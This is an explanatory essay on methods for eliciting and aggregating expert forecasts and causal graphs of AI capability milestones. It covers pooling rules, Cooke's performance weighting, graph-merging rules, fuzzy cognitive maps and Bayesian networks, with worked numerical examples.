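Experts give ranges at very different confidence levels, so the analyst converts them to a common level. Suppose an expert estimates that next year's best AI system will manage software tasks of 20 hours, with a range of 10 to 30 hours and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5 to 35 hours. This crudely assumes that the expert's uncertainty grows evenly in both directions, but it prevents a cautious expert's 90%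 range from looking less precise than a colleague's 60% range just because they chose different levels.

In the application of the IDEA protocol that Bolger and Wright describe, experts had a couple of weeks to research yes-or-no questions about geopolitics before giving their first answers. The questions had to be short-term because the organisers wanted to use the outcomes to select and weight the experts. Success on such questions is limited evidence that the protocol works for a milestone ten years away. IDEA also combines private research, ranges, discussion and revision, so if a panel does well, it is hard to tell which of these helped.

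### Why the pooling rule matters

If one expert gives a milestone a 10% chance and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 30%. The analyst could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 9 for the first expert and 1 to 1 for the second, so the geometric mean is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

Five percentage points may not matter much, but the gap grows when one expert is very confident. If two experts answer 0.1% and 50%, the average is about 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. A government that had decided to act at 10% would act if it used the average and wait if it used the geometric mean. The average is natural if one of the two experts is probably right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean gives more influence to extreme answers, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero whatever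 the other experts say. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the number they want.

Averaging experts' ranges can mislead even more. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is 90% sure of 2048 to 2050. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2038 to 2040, a narrow period that both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 real studies, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the ranges produced by averaging the ends. Grace and colleagues avoided this mistake in their AI survey by averaging respondents' probability curves rather than their years.

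The way experts' estimates are combined can make a large difference even when the user wants only one number. At the CDC, the American public health agency, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when the analysts combined the full distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from combining distributions first, with equal weights in both cases. It is therefore worth asking experts for ranges even if nobody plans to publish them.

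### Cooke's classical model

Some experts may be much better than others, and equal weights do not reflect this. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how they answer test questions. The analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert states the three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the number line into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if she is well calibrated.

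The calibration score measures how badly the actual shares fit these percentages. With $N$ test questions, let $s_k$ be the share of true values in bin $k$ and $p_k$ the share that belongs there. The analyst computes

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and then finds the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is larger than $T$. That probability is the score. It is close to 1 when the fit is good and close to 0 when it is bad.

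Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and the true values fall into her bins 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The expected numbers are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Since $N s_k$ is just the count in each bin,

$$T = 2\left(4\ln\tfrac{4}{1} + 6\ln\tfrac{6}{9} + 6\ln\tfrac{6}{9} + 4\ln\tfrac{4}{1}\right) \approx 12.45,$$

which gives a score of about 0.006. Eight truths fell outside her 90% ranges when only two should have, so her ranges were much too narrow. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly about six times in a thousand. A colleague with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 would score about 0.83, almost 140 times as much.

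An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Information scores vary much less between experts than calibration scores do, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration.

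Of the 530 experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters would fail the calibration test at the 5% level. The resulting weights can be extremely unequal. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best-scoring combination gave all the weight to the single best expert. Relying on one expert may be sensible for estimating one number, but it would be a strange way to choose milestones for a map, since the organisers invited several disciplines to get milestones that no single expert would think of.

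### Do the weights work on new questions?

Early tests of the model had an obvious weakness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Louis Goossens, in their comparison of 45 studies, judged the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. They also used the same score for both, which may have favoured the model. A fair test needs new questions, but the quantities clients want to know are seldom observed, so researchers instead set the weights with some of the test questions and judge them on the rest.

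Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the weighted forecast on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

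Cooke objects that holding out one question at a time to test performance weights biases the test against them. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally badly, so they get equal weights and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has the better record and gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. When this is repeated for all ten tosses, the likelihood of the results is about a hundredth of what it was under the 50% forecast. The objection is good, but it does not show how large the bias is in real studies.

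Colson and Cooke used larger splits. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions, checked them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The measure was still Cooke's own product of calibration and information, so half of the original criticism still applies.

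Performance weights did better overall than equal weights because their ranges were much narrower, even though their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower (0.43, compared with 0.54). This is usually a good tradeoff for a scientist who needs a precise estimate, but a ministry that wants a range wide enough to contain the arrival date of a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer equal weights.

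Another objection is that a few questions cannot separate skill from luck. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Panels typically answer about ten test questions.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts score better than others only by luck. For each of 49 studies, they built 1,000 artificial panels in which every "expert" was a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the artificial panels' scores in two or three studies. It did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts really are better than others, but the researchers estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real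 differences between experts.

It also does not show that ten questions are enough to identify the better experts in a particular panel. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, analysts calculated weights from different sets of 13 of the 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the set. The evidence supports performance weighting as a general policy more than it supports any one set of weights.

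### What would serve as test questions for AI?

The test questions should be close to the real ones, as Bolger and Wright stress. They mention Kevin Wilson's suggestion that short-term forecasts could serve as test questions for long-term ones. There are plenty of short-term forecasts to make about AI, such as the value of METR's task-length measure at the end of 2026. Organisers would not have to wait for the outcomes if an AI company or a testing institute shared unpublished results with them. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for unpublished measurements of this kind, and they found that agreeing on the questions often takes more effort than producing them.

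Many AI results depend on the same few causes. If an unexpectedly strong model comes out in the spring, scores in coding, mathematics and hacking may all exceed the forecasts. An expert who misjudged only that model then seems to have made many separate mistakes. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) shows that the standard score treats such an expert unfairly because it assumes the questions are independent. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real social science studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 related questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

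The simplest correction is to use this effective number of questions in the formula. If the 20 questions in the worked case were equivalent to 12 independent ones, $T$ would fall from 12.45 to about 7.5, the score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.06, and the expert would narrowly pass a test at the 5% level. Adding more questions of the same sort does not solve the problem. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. An AI panel would need to mix questions about benchmark scores with questions about other things, such as computing prices, the number of firms using a product, or the results of small experiments.

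Forecasts of scores would also test the wrong skill for part of the canary method, because someone may be good at extending a trend in coding ability without knowing what coding ability depends on. To test judgements about the graph's arrows, organisers could use experiments in which researchers remove something from a system, such as its memory or part of its training data, and measure how much its other abilities get worse. Before seeing the results, each expert would give a range for the drop in each ability.

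## Do groups draw better causal graphs than individuals?

Researchers have tested ways of combining experts' numbers for decades, but they have run few experiments on combining experts' graphs. Burgman, Layman and French observe in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* that one analyst usually chooses the structure of a risk model, without the safeguards a careful organiser would use for a single probability. In the few experiments on graphs, people drew better graphs after seeing other people's, and maps that combined many people's knowledge came close to scientists' own. But the researchers could always score the graphs against a reference answer, which nobody has for a graph of future AI capabilities.

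A graph drawn by too few people can leave out something important. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modellers advised shielding the vulnerable, but their models omitted the agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. More than 20,000 people later died in those homes. Burgman and colleagues quote one modeller, Ian Hall, who thought many academics and policymakers could have told his team about the staff "if we'd asked them".

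### Two ways to reach a shared graph

Cremer and Whittlestone allow a group to build its causal graph in either of two ways. The members can draw a single graph together and vote on the arrows they can't agree on, or each can draw a graph alone and have a facilitator merge the results.

People who draw a causal graph together can agree on what a node means before anyone attaches an arrow to it. But they may also defer to whoever speaks with the most authority, so a famous machine-learning researcher might decide every arrow connected to a node such as memory. Having people draw individually avoids this and can be quick, since a facilitator can build a map with one participant in under an hour. However, people who work separately choose different nodes, which makes their graphs difficult to combine afterwards.

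At a workshop on Australian forest fires that Burgman and colleagues describe, one group built its map around moisture and another around microclimate. To combine 13 maps, the organisers reduced them to common themes and drew thicker arrows for the links that came up most often. This worked well enough for showing what people thought mattered. The method would work less well for capability milestones, because a theme broad enough to cover two people's milestones is usually too vague to check.

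How people are asked also affects how many arrows they draw. Burgman and colleagues report that people who consider every pair of factors produce much larger maps, with many more links, than people who draw freely. If experts in one canary workshop considered every pair and experts in another drew freely, the first workshop would probably find more nodes with many outgoing arrows, even if both groups held the same beliefs.

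### How the merging rule changes the map

Suppose three experts, Ana, Ben and Cal, draw maps with the same four nodes. The nodes are memory (an AI system can recall a month of its own work), planning (it can finish a task of fifty steps), coding (it can repair faulty software unaided) and hacking (it can win a competition against human teams). Each expert gives each arrow a weight between 0 and 1 to show how strong the influence is.

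| Arrow | Ana | Ben | Cal | Average of those who drew it | Average with blanks as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memory → planning | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| memory → coding | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| memory → hacking | – | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| planning → coding | – | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| planning → hacking | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| coding → hacking | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

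The union rule keeps every arrow that anyone drew, so all six stay in this graph. Memory then has three outgoing arrows, planning has two and coding has one, so memory looks like the canary.

Majority vote keeps only the arrows that more than half of the experts drew. Here, those are the arrows from memory to planning and from coding to hacking. The merged map therefore has no route from memory to hacking, although all three experts drew one. Ana's goes through planning, Ben's goes through planning and then coding, and Cal's is direct. Voting arrow by arrow can thus lose a conclusion that every member of the group accepts. To guard against this, the facilitator could also ask the experts whether memory matters for hacking by any route, and compare their answers with the merged map.

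The result of averaging depends on how the facilitator treats blanks. According to *How to Combine Models?* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023), the usual method for fuzzy cognitive maps keeps every arrow that anyone drew and averages its weight over only the people who drew it. This makes the arrow from memory to hacking the strongest on the map, though only Cal drew it. If blanks count as zero, its weight falls to 0.3. If the facilitator then drops every arrow below 0.25, three remain, and two of them involve memory. The facilitator should ask whether each blank meant "no influence" or "I don't know", because that determines whether it should count as zero.

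Schuerkamp and colleagues mainly criticize the usual method for keeping one person's mistake in the combined graph. Their example is someone who believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that it does them no good. A stricter rule, intersection, keeps only the arrows that everyone drew. It would remove the mistake, but in the four-node example it would leave only the arrow from coding to hacking, which is so obvious that a group would hardly need a workshop to find it.

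Merging can also create loops that no expert drew. If Ben draws an arrow from planning to coding and Cal draws one from coding to planning, the union contains both. Majority vote can also create a loop. Out of three experts, one pair might draw an arrow from memory to planning, a different pair from planning to coding, and the remaining pair from coding to memory. The merged map then has a loop even if none of the individual maps does. Such a loop may describe something real, but some methods of calculating probabilities from a graph don't allow loops, so somebody has to decide which arrow to remove.

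Schuerkamp and colleagues think the choice of rule should depend on what the map is for. If it records people's values, the rule should have properties the participants consider fair, such as treating everyone alike. If it describes a system that works the same way whatever people believe, the best rule is the one that brings the merged map closest to that system. A map of AI capabilities describes such a system, because whether better memory would help with hacking doesn't depend on what experts believe. But organisers can't yet measure how far each merged map is from the truth, so they have no direct way to choose the best rule. They can at least publish how many experts drew each arrow, so that readers can apply a different rule and see whether the canaries change.

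### What happened when people saw each other's graphs

In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues gave people a little training and asked them to draw graphs for two reasoning problems. The graphs were the structures of Bayesian networks, which are loop-free causal graphs whose nodes also carry probabilities. Each participant then rated six other graphs for each problem on a seven-point scale and could revise their own.

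The researchers scored the graphs against a correct one. Revised graphs were better on average than first drafts, by a medium-sized margin, and the top-rated graphs were better by a large one. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising. But rating can't produce a graph better than the best one being rated, so Bolger and colleagues suggest doing both.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same project, describes two features of the experiment that made the task easier than a real panel's would be. The researchers told participants that the six graphs came from members of their own group, but had actually collected them earlier from similar people and selected which ones to show. Participants also picked their nodes from a list. The experiment therefore shows that people can improve their arrows when they see a chosen set of alternatives,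 but not that a group can decide what the nodes should be, which is much of the work of mapping AI milestones.

Participants used BARD, a web system that the same research programme developed for the intelligence research agency IARPA. The system leads a small group through six steps (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020, *BARD*): exploring the problem, choosing the nodes, drawing the arrows, setting the probabilities, checking how the network responds to evidence, and writing a report. At each step, members first work alone and can see other people's work only after publishing their own. Members are anonymous, and a facilitator may combine their work into a group version.

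This is a form of Delphi without fixed rounds, since members can return to an earlier step whenever they like. In exchange for this freedom, Korb and colleagues accept that members see each other's answers directly instead of a summary, which may bring back some of the biases Delphi was designed to avoid.

Korb and colleagues then tested the whole system. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, participants tackled three probability problems. In one, they had to judge how much weight to give a second piece of evidence that might share the faults of the first. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for the reasons behind them.

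The teams did much better on all three problems, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. If those scores followed a bell curve, the smallest difference would put the average team ahead of about 92% of individuals. On average, the teams earned 41% of the available points and the individuals earned 17%.

It is hard to say how much of this came from working in a group, because BARD teams also had a tool for building Bayesian networks, training in how to use it, a report template, and software that drafted explanations. Korb and colleagues did not test groups without BARD. A team could also submit the best report that any of its members had written. With about five active members, it would tend to beat the average individual even if the members learned nothing from each other.

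An earlier experiment on two of the same problems suggests an even smaller role for groups. Individuals who used BARD alone earned 48% of the points, compared with 32% for people who had only a word processor, an advantage of 0.8 standard deviations. The BARD teams' average advantage was about twice as large, at 1.7, but mainly because their comparison group scored so low. The lone BARD users scored higher than the teams did. Korb and colleagues treat the teams' larger advantage as some evidence that teamwork helps. Comparing the two experiments can't settle whether it does, because the lone users came from a different pool of participants, worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers.

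The markers also had to score written reports rather than graphs, because the people working alone with Google's software had no graphs to score. A team could have earned points for a sound explanation even if its graph was faulty.

No independent test has produced results to compare with these. IARPA's testers planned a larger trial of BARD and three rival systems, but so many of the volunteers, who received little compensation, dropped out that the testers stopped early without usable data. Korb and colleagues paid their participants and still lost about half of them, at similar rates among teams and individuals. They had also built the system they were testing and chosen problems that suited it.

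A canary workshop could reasonably have each expert draw a graph alone, rate several other experts' graphs and then revise their own. This part of the process has the most direct evidence behind it and takes little effort.

### Anglers who know about pike

The fisheries studies are closer to the canary problem, because the participants drew on their own experience and no problem sheet contained the answer. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (2020), Aminpour, Gray and colleagues averaged participants' maps of what affects a fish population. According to Michigan State University's *Fishing communities can model ecosystems as accurately as scientific experts*, the fish were pike and the participants were more than 200 German anglers, board members of fishing clubs and others. The averaged map from a mixed crowd was comparable to the best scientific understanding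 and better than the maps from groups of one kind of person.

Aminpour and colleagues found, however, that averaging more people's maps could make the result worse. When they averaged within each type of participant first, and then across the types, larger samples did better. The university's announcement mentions only that accuracy improves when more anglers take part.

A likely explanation is that people of the same type make similar mistakes. Suppose the true weight of an arrow is 0.5, and that anglers typically say 0.9, club officials 0.5 and fishery managers 0.1. With ten people of each type, the average is correct. If 70 more anglers join, the simple average rises to 0.78, whereas averaging within each type and then across the three types still gives 0.5. The second method works here only because the groups' errors cancel out. If all three groups exaggerated the influence, no way of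 averaging them would remove the error.

Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems*, repeated the exercise with people who fish for striped bass in Massachusetts or manage the fishery there. A panel of scientists, who did not know which group had produced which map, ranked the mixed groups' maps above those of uniform groups. The researchers then assembled many virtual groups and compared their maps with an existing model used to manage the fishery. Mixed groups did better again, as long as the merging method kept the combined map from becoming too complicated. *Stakeholder diversity matters*, a later study of bonefish, also found an advantage for diverse groups, but its participants judged the condition and trend of the stock rather than drawing causal arrows.

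This is the best evidence for Cremer and Whittlestone's advice to mix disciplines. It also suggests that organisers should average the maps within each discipline before combining them across disciplines. More than half of Cremer's interviewees worked in machine learning or computer science, so if all the interviewees had drawn maps and an analyst had taken a simple average, any blind spot common to those two fields would have dominated the result. Averaging within disciplines first would prevent this, but the personal mistakes of the panel's only neuroscientist would then have counted as much as the shared view of nine machine-learning researchers. That is another reason to recruit several people from each discipline.

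There are also reasons to expect less from AI experts than from anglers. Somebody who has fished the same lake for twenty years has seen what happens after a hard winter, but nobody has had such feedback about HLMI. The fisheries researchers also measured success by how closely the anglers' map matched what scientists already believed. The nearest equivalent to those scientists would be the AI researchers drawing the map, so there would be no separate group of experts to compare it against.

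### Asking a crowd about one arrow at a time

Drawing a whole graph takes a lot of each expert's time. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, propose dividing the work among many people, each of whom answers questions about the pairs of factors they know. A neuroscientist could answer questions about memory but not software. A computer would choose each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the graph as much as possible. Lin and colleagues point to an earlier study in which about 100 participants supplied a network of 394 nodes, so a map with 34 milestones should not be too large.

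Lin and colleagues compare two kinds of question. The first is about the arrow itself, such as whether memory helps planning, planning helps memory, or there is no direct link. The second is about which of the two lies further upstream, and how sure the person is. Lin and colleagues expect the upstream question to work better when people make mistakes, because it allows for degrees of confidence. Its drawback for finding canaries is that knowing memory comes early in the sequence doesn't show how many other abilities depend on it directly, so a panel that counts outgoing arrows has to ask about the arrows at some point.

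The proposal also includes a statistical model of each contributor, which would estimate from the pattern of their answers how much they know, how often they are right, whether their confidence is justified and whether they are answering in good faith. Their answers would then be weighted based on these estimates. This resembles Cooke's performance weights but doesn't require test questions with known answers.

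To show that contributors differ, Lin and colleagues surveyed 20 people about a standard teaching example, a network about lung disease with eight nodes and eight arrows. Some participants gave strong answers to nearly every question, while others were confident about some pairs of nodes and doubtful about the rest. Participants broadly agreed on some pairs but not on others. These results are a good reason not to treat all contributors alike, but a strong answer may still be wrong.

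The hardest case for this method is a mistake that most of the crowd shares. Without known answers, a model that rates contributors partly by how well they fit with the others may rate the one person who is right as unreliable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that widely held false beliefs are a challenge, and suggest repeating questions in different forms because people with spurious beliefs often contradict themselves. That would catch careless answers but could miss a wrong theory that is consistent.

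They also suggest using language models as extra contributors and as a check on the crowd's misconceptions, but warn that the models hallucinate and tend to mistake association for causation. The check is weakest for widely shared misconceptions, where it is most needed, because language models learn largely from what people have written and may well have picked up the same ones.

### Agreement without a reference answer

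When experts map AI's future, the organisers can measure how far they agree but can't yet measure whether the map is accurate. Agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if the experts had reached their views independently, but AI researchers read many of the same papers and attend the same conferences. Some may also have seen Cremer and Whittlestone's map, so if they agreed that flexible memory is a canary, they could partly be repeating what they read there.

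If HLMI arrived in the year that a map implied, this would not show that the map's arrows were correct, because errors can cancel out. Burgman and colleagues describe a test in which 13 European research groups received the same data on fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Each group separately built a model to estimate how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies. The two sets of results that Burgman and colleagues discuss differed considerably. One group's estimates for 1989 were generally too low because it had wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. It also overestimated how much people varied, and for the most contaminated people the two errors cancelled out, so its figures matched the measurements.

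Disagreement is often more useful to the organisers than agreement. The convenors of the forest-fire workshop concluded that comparing the different maps was one of the main benefits of having them, more so than reaching a consensus. A majority vote would hide the disagreement, because an arrow approved by eight votes to seven would look the same as any other.

Organisers could also give the same milestones to two separate panels and compare the canaries they pick. If the panels picked different ones, a regulator would know not to rely on either list. If they picked the same ones, the result would at least not depend on who was on the panel, though both panels could still make the same mistake.

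Experiments that remove an ability from a current AI system could soon show whether a few of the arrows are correct. Organisers could merge the experts' arrows by union, by majority and by averaging within disciplines, and see which merged graph best predicts the experimental results. They would then have a reason to prefer that rule for the rest of the graph, although it might not work for abilities that no system has yet.

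## What does an arrow claim, and how can a graph give probabilities?

An experiment can test an arrow only if the experts have said what it means. Cremer and Whittlestone require only that an arrow mean that one kind of progress helps another. Experts may add detail, for example that better memory helps with planning only beyond a certain level. In practice, people use the same arrow to make several claims, each of which needs its own test and fits a different way of calculating probabilities.

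### Five readings of one arrow

Ana and Ben, two of the imaginary experts who mapped four milestones, both drew an arrow from the memory milestone (recalling a month of work) to the planning milestone (finishing a fifty-step task).

Ana may mean that memory is necessary. A single system that finished such tasks without the memory would prove her wrong. The order in which the milestones arrive is a weaker test, because they could arrive in the order Ana expected even if memory is not necessary. This would happen if one company built a system with a long memory and another later built a system that finished the tasks without one.

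Ben may mean that memory is sufficient, so any system with the memory can plan. A system that remembers everything and still fails at step twelve of a plan would refute this. If he means only that planning will follow eventually, he has to set a deadline, because otherwise he can always reply that it hasn't happened yet.

A weaker claim is that memory makes planning more likely. One system that plans without memory doesn't refute this, and neither does one that has memory but can't plan. To refute it, testers would have to add memory to a random half of a large set of systems and find that planning was no more common in that half than in the other. Nobody can run this test on HLMI, because the world will reach HLMI at most once.

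Memory might also just make planning arrive sooner. Suppose planning is almost certain to arrive by 2050 either way, but memory would bring it forward from 2034 to 2030. Memory then hardly raises the chance of planning by 2050 but greatly raises the chance by 2031. An expert who says memory makes planning likelier therefore needs to give a date. If research teams with the memory took as long to reach planning as similar teams without it, that would be evidence against a speed-up.

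Finally, memory and planning may arrive together only because something else, such as more computing power, produces both. The graph should then have an arrow from computing power to each of them and no arrow between memory and planning. Nicholson and colleagues note that people often mistake a correlation for direct causation when a hidden common cause is more likely. This explanation would be wrong if removing only the memory from a finished system made its planning worse, because that would show that planning depends on memory.

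### Two milestones with a shared cause

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of continued scaling, S, which means that companies keep training models with more and more data and computing power. Milestone A is repairing faulty software unaided by 2030. It has a probability of 0.9 if scaling continues and 0.3 if it doesn't. Milestone B is reading medical scans as well as a radiologist by 2030, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Neither ability helps with the other. Then

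$$P(A) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$$

$$P(B) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

If A and B were independent, the chance of both would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. But scaling either helps both or helps neither, so the analyst has to work out each case separately:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.39$$

The chance that neither arrives is also higher than it would be if the two were independent, at 0.29 instead of 0.20. A ministry that had to prepare for both at once would underestimate the risk of their arriving together if it multiplied two survey results.

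Learning that A has arrived raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.65 (0.39/0.6). Learning that B has arrived raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.78. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 1.3. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that this ratio is always the same in both directions. The ratio therefore can't show which way an arrow should point, or whether there should be one.

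Once somebody knows whether scaling continued, learning whether A happened doesn't change the probability of B, which is 0.8 if scaling continued and 0.2 if it stopped. Statisticians call this screening off. A regulator also has to distinguish between observing that A hasn't happened and preventing A. If 2030 passes without A, the probability that B has arrived drops to 0.275, because scaling has probably stopped. If the regulator bans software repair by AI and companies go on scaling as before, the probability of B remains 0.5, so blocking A would do nothing to prevent B, even though A is a useful sign of it.

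### Running a fuzzy cognitive map

Nobody could run Cremer and Whittlestone's fuzzy cognitive map, because it had no weights. With weights, an analyst sets some nodes to a starting value and repeatedly updates the rest:

$$x_j(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i(t) + I_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$ (negative if $i$ hinders $j$), and $I_j(t)$ is any influence on $j$ from outside the map. The function $f$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) describes two common choices for $f$. One is a hard threshold, which gives 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The other is the logistic curve $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-cx})$, which rises smoothly. The analyst picks $c$, and a larger $c$ makes the curve steeper.

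Ana's map had three arrows: memory to planning (0.6), planning to hacking (0.5) and coding to hacking (0.8). Hacking meant winning a competition against human teams. To see what better memory would do, we hold memory at 1, start everything else at 0, and use the logistic curve with $c = 1$.

In step 1, planning receives 0.6 × 1 and becomes $f(0.6) \approx 0.65$. Coding and hacking receive nothing, and each becomes $f(0) = 0.5$.

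In step 2, planning and coding keep their values. Hacking receives 0.5 × 0.65 from planning and 0.8 × 0.5 from coding, which sum to about 0.72, so its value becomes $f(0.72) \approx 0.67$. The values stay the same in later steps.

Most of this 0.67 comes from the curve, which gives 0.5 to any node that receives no input, so it is not a 67% chance that AI wins the competition. If the analyst holds memory at 0 and repeats the two steps, hacking still reaches 0.66. With $c = 5$ and memory held at 1, hacking would reach 0.99, and with the hard threshold it would reach 1, although Ana's beliefs are the same in every case. *Combining Fuzzy Cognitive Maps and Discrete Random Variables* (2015) concludes that such results can only be read qualitatively, because they depend strongly on the function and on how finely people grade the weights.

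Another problem is that a node's value in a fuzzy cognitive map is a degree, not a probability. Osoba and Kosko explain the difference with the sentence "There is a 20% chance of light rain tomorrow". The 20% is a probability, while the lightness of the rain is a matter of degree. A value of 0.67 for hacking could mean that AI systems were two-thirds of the way to winning, but nobody has defined what two-thirds of the way is. Osoba and Kosko also built a map of conflict between the United States and China, which predicted warlike conflict for nearly 80% of the starting scenarios. Every scenario counts equally in that figure, so it would be a probability of war only if the scenarios were equally likely.

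The steps don't correspond to dates either, because the rule doesn't set how long a step takes. In Osoba and Kosko's simplest example, a shark appears, the dolphins flee, they tire, they rest, and their resting attracts a shark again. The map repeats these four states forever in the same order, but a cycle could last an hour or a week.

This makes fuzzy cognitive maps most useful for working out which way a change pushes the rest of the system, which doesn't require precise estimates from experts. Osoba and Kosko argue that experts agree far more readily on whether an influence is positive or negative than on its size, and that even one expert may give different sizes on different days.

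### Bayesian networks

To get probabilities out of a graph, experts have to put probabilities in. In a Bayesian network, each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

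The scaling example is a small Bayesian network, in which $P(S, A, B) = P(S)\,P(A \mid S)\,P(B \mid S)$. It needs five probabilities, one for scaling and two for each milestone. Ana's map needs eight: one each for memory and coding, two for planning and four for hacking. Without the graph, she would need 15 to cover every combination of the four yes-or-no nodes.

Osoba and Kosko warn that multiplying probabilities along a path in such a graph is generally wrong. Suppose planning has a probability of 0.8 given memory, and hacking has a probability of 0.5 given planning. The product, 0.4, leaves out the futures in which AI wins the hacking competition without planning. If hacking has a probability of 0.1 given no planning, and memory affects hacking only through planning, the probability of hacking given memory is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

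A Bayesian network can also reason from effects back to causes, which a fuzzy cognitive map can't easily do. Nicholson and colleagues give the example of a swimmer facing a drug test. Before the test, the probability that she has cheated is 1%. A positive result raises it to 32%, and a second one to 96%. She then turns out to have been taking a medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49%. The same reasoning could apply to a company that keeps its models private. If its system unexpectedly won a hacking competition, outsiders should think it more likely that the company had solved memory, then lower that estimate if they learned of another explanation for the win.

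The difficulty is the size of the tables. A yes-or-no node with $n$ yes-or-no parents needs $2^n$ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states, so three parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. To count the probabilities for nodes with more than two states, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, multiply together the parents' numbers of states, then multiply by one less than the child's number of states. They warn that experts asked so many questions tire and become more prone to bias. The questions are also hard, since few people have a view on how likely a milestone is if the first, fourth and seventh of its ten prerequisites are in place and the others are not.

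### Why prerequisites need AND

Analysts can avoid most of these questions if they assume a simple rule for how the parents combine. The best-known rule, noisy-OR, treats each parent as a cause that might produce the effect by itself:

$$P(Y \mid x) = 1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i:\,x_i = 1}(1 - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that cause $i$ would produce $Y$ alone, and the product covers only the causes that are present. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) recommends including $p_0$ as a base rate for all other causes. Experts then give $n + 1$ numbers instead of $2^n$. In that paper's example with three causes, noisy-OR almost exactly reproduced the eight probabilities an expert had given directly. For a node with more levels, a version of the rule cut the number of questions from 54 to 10.

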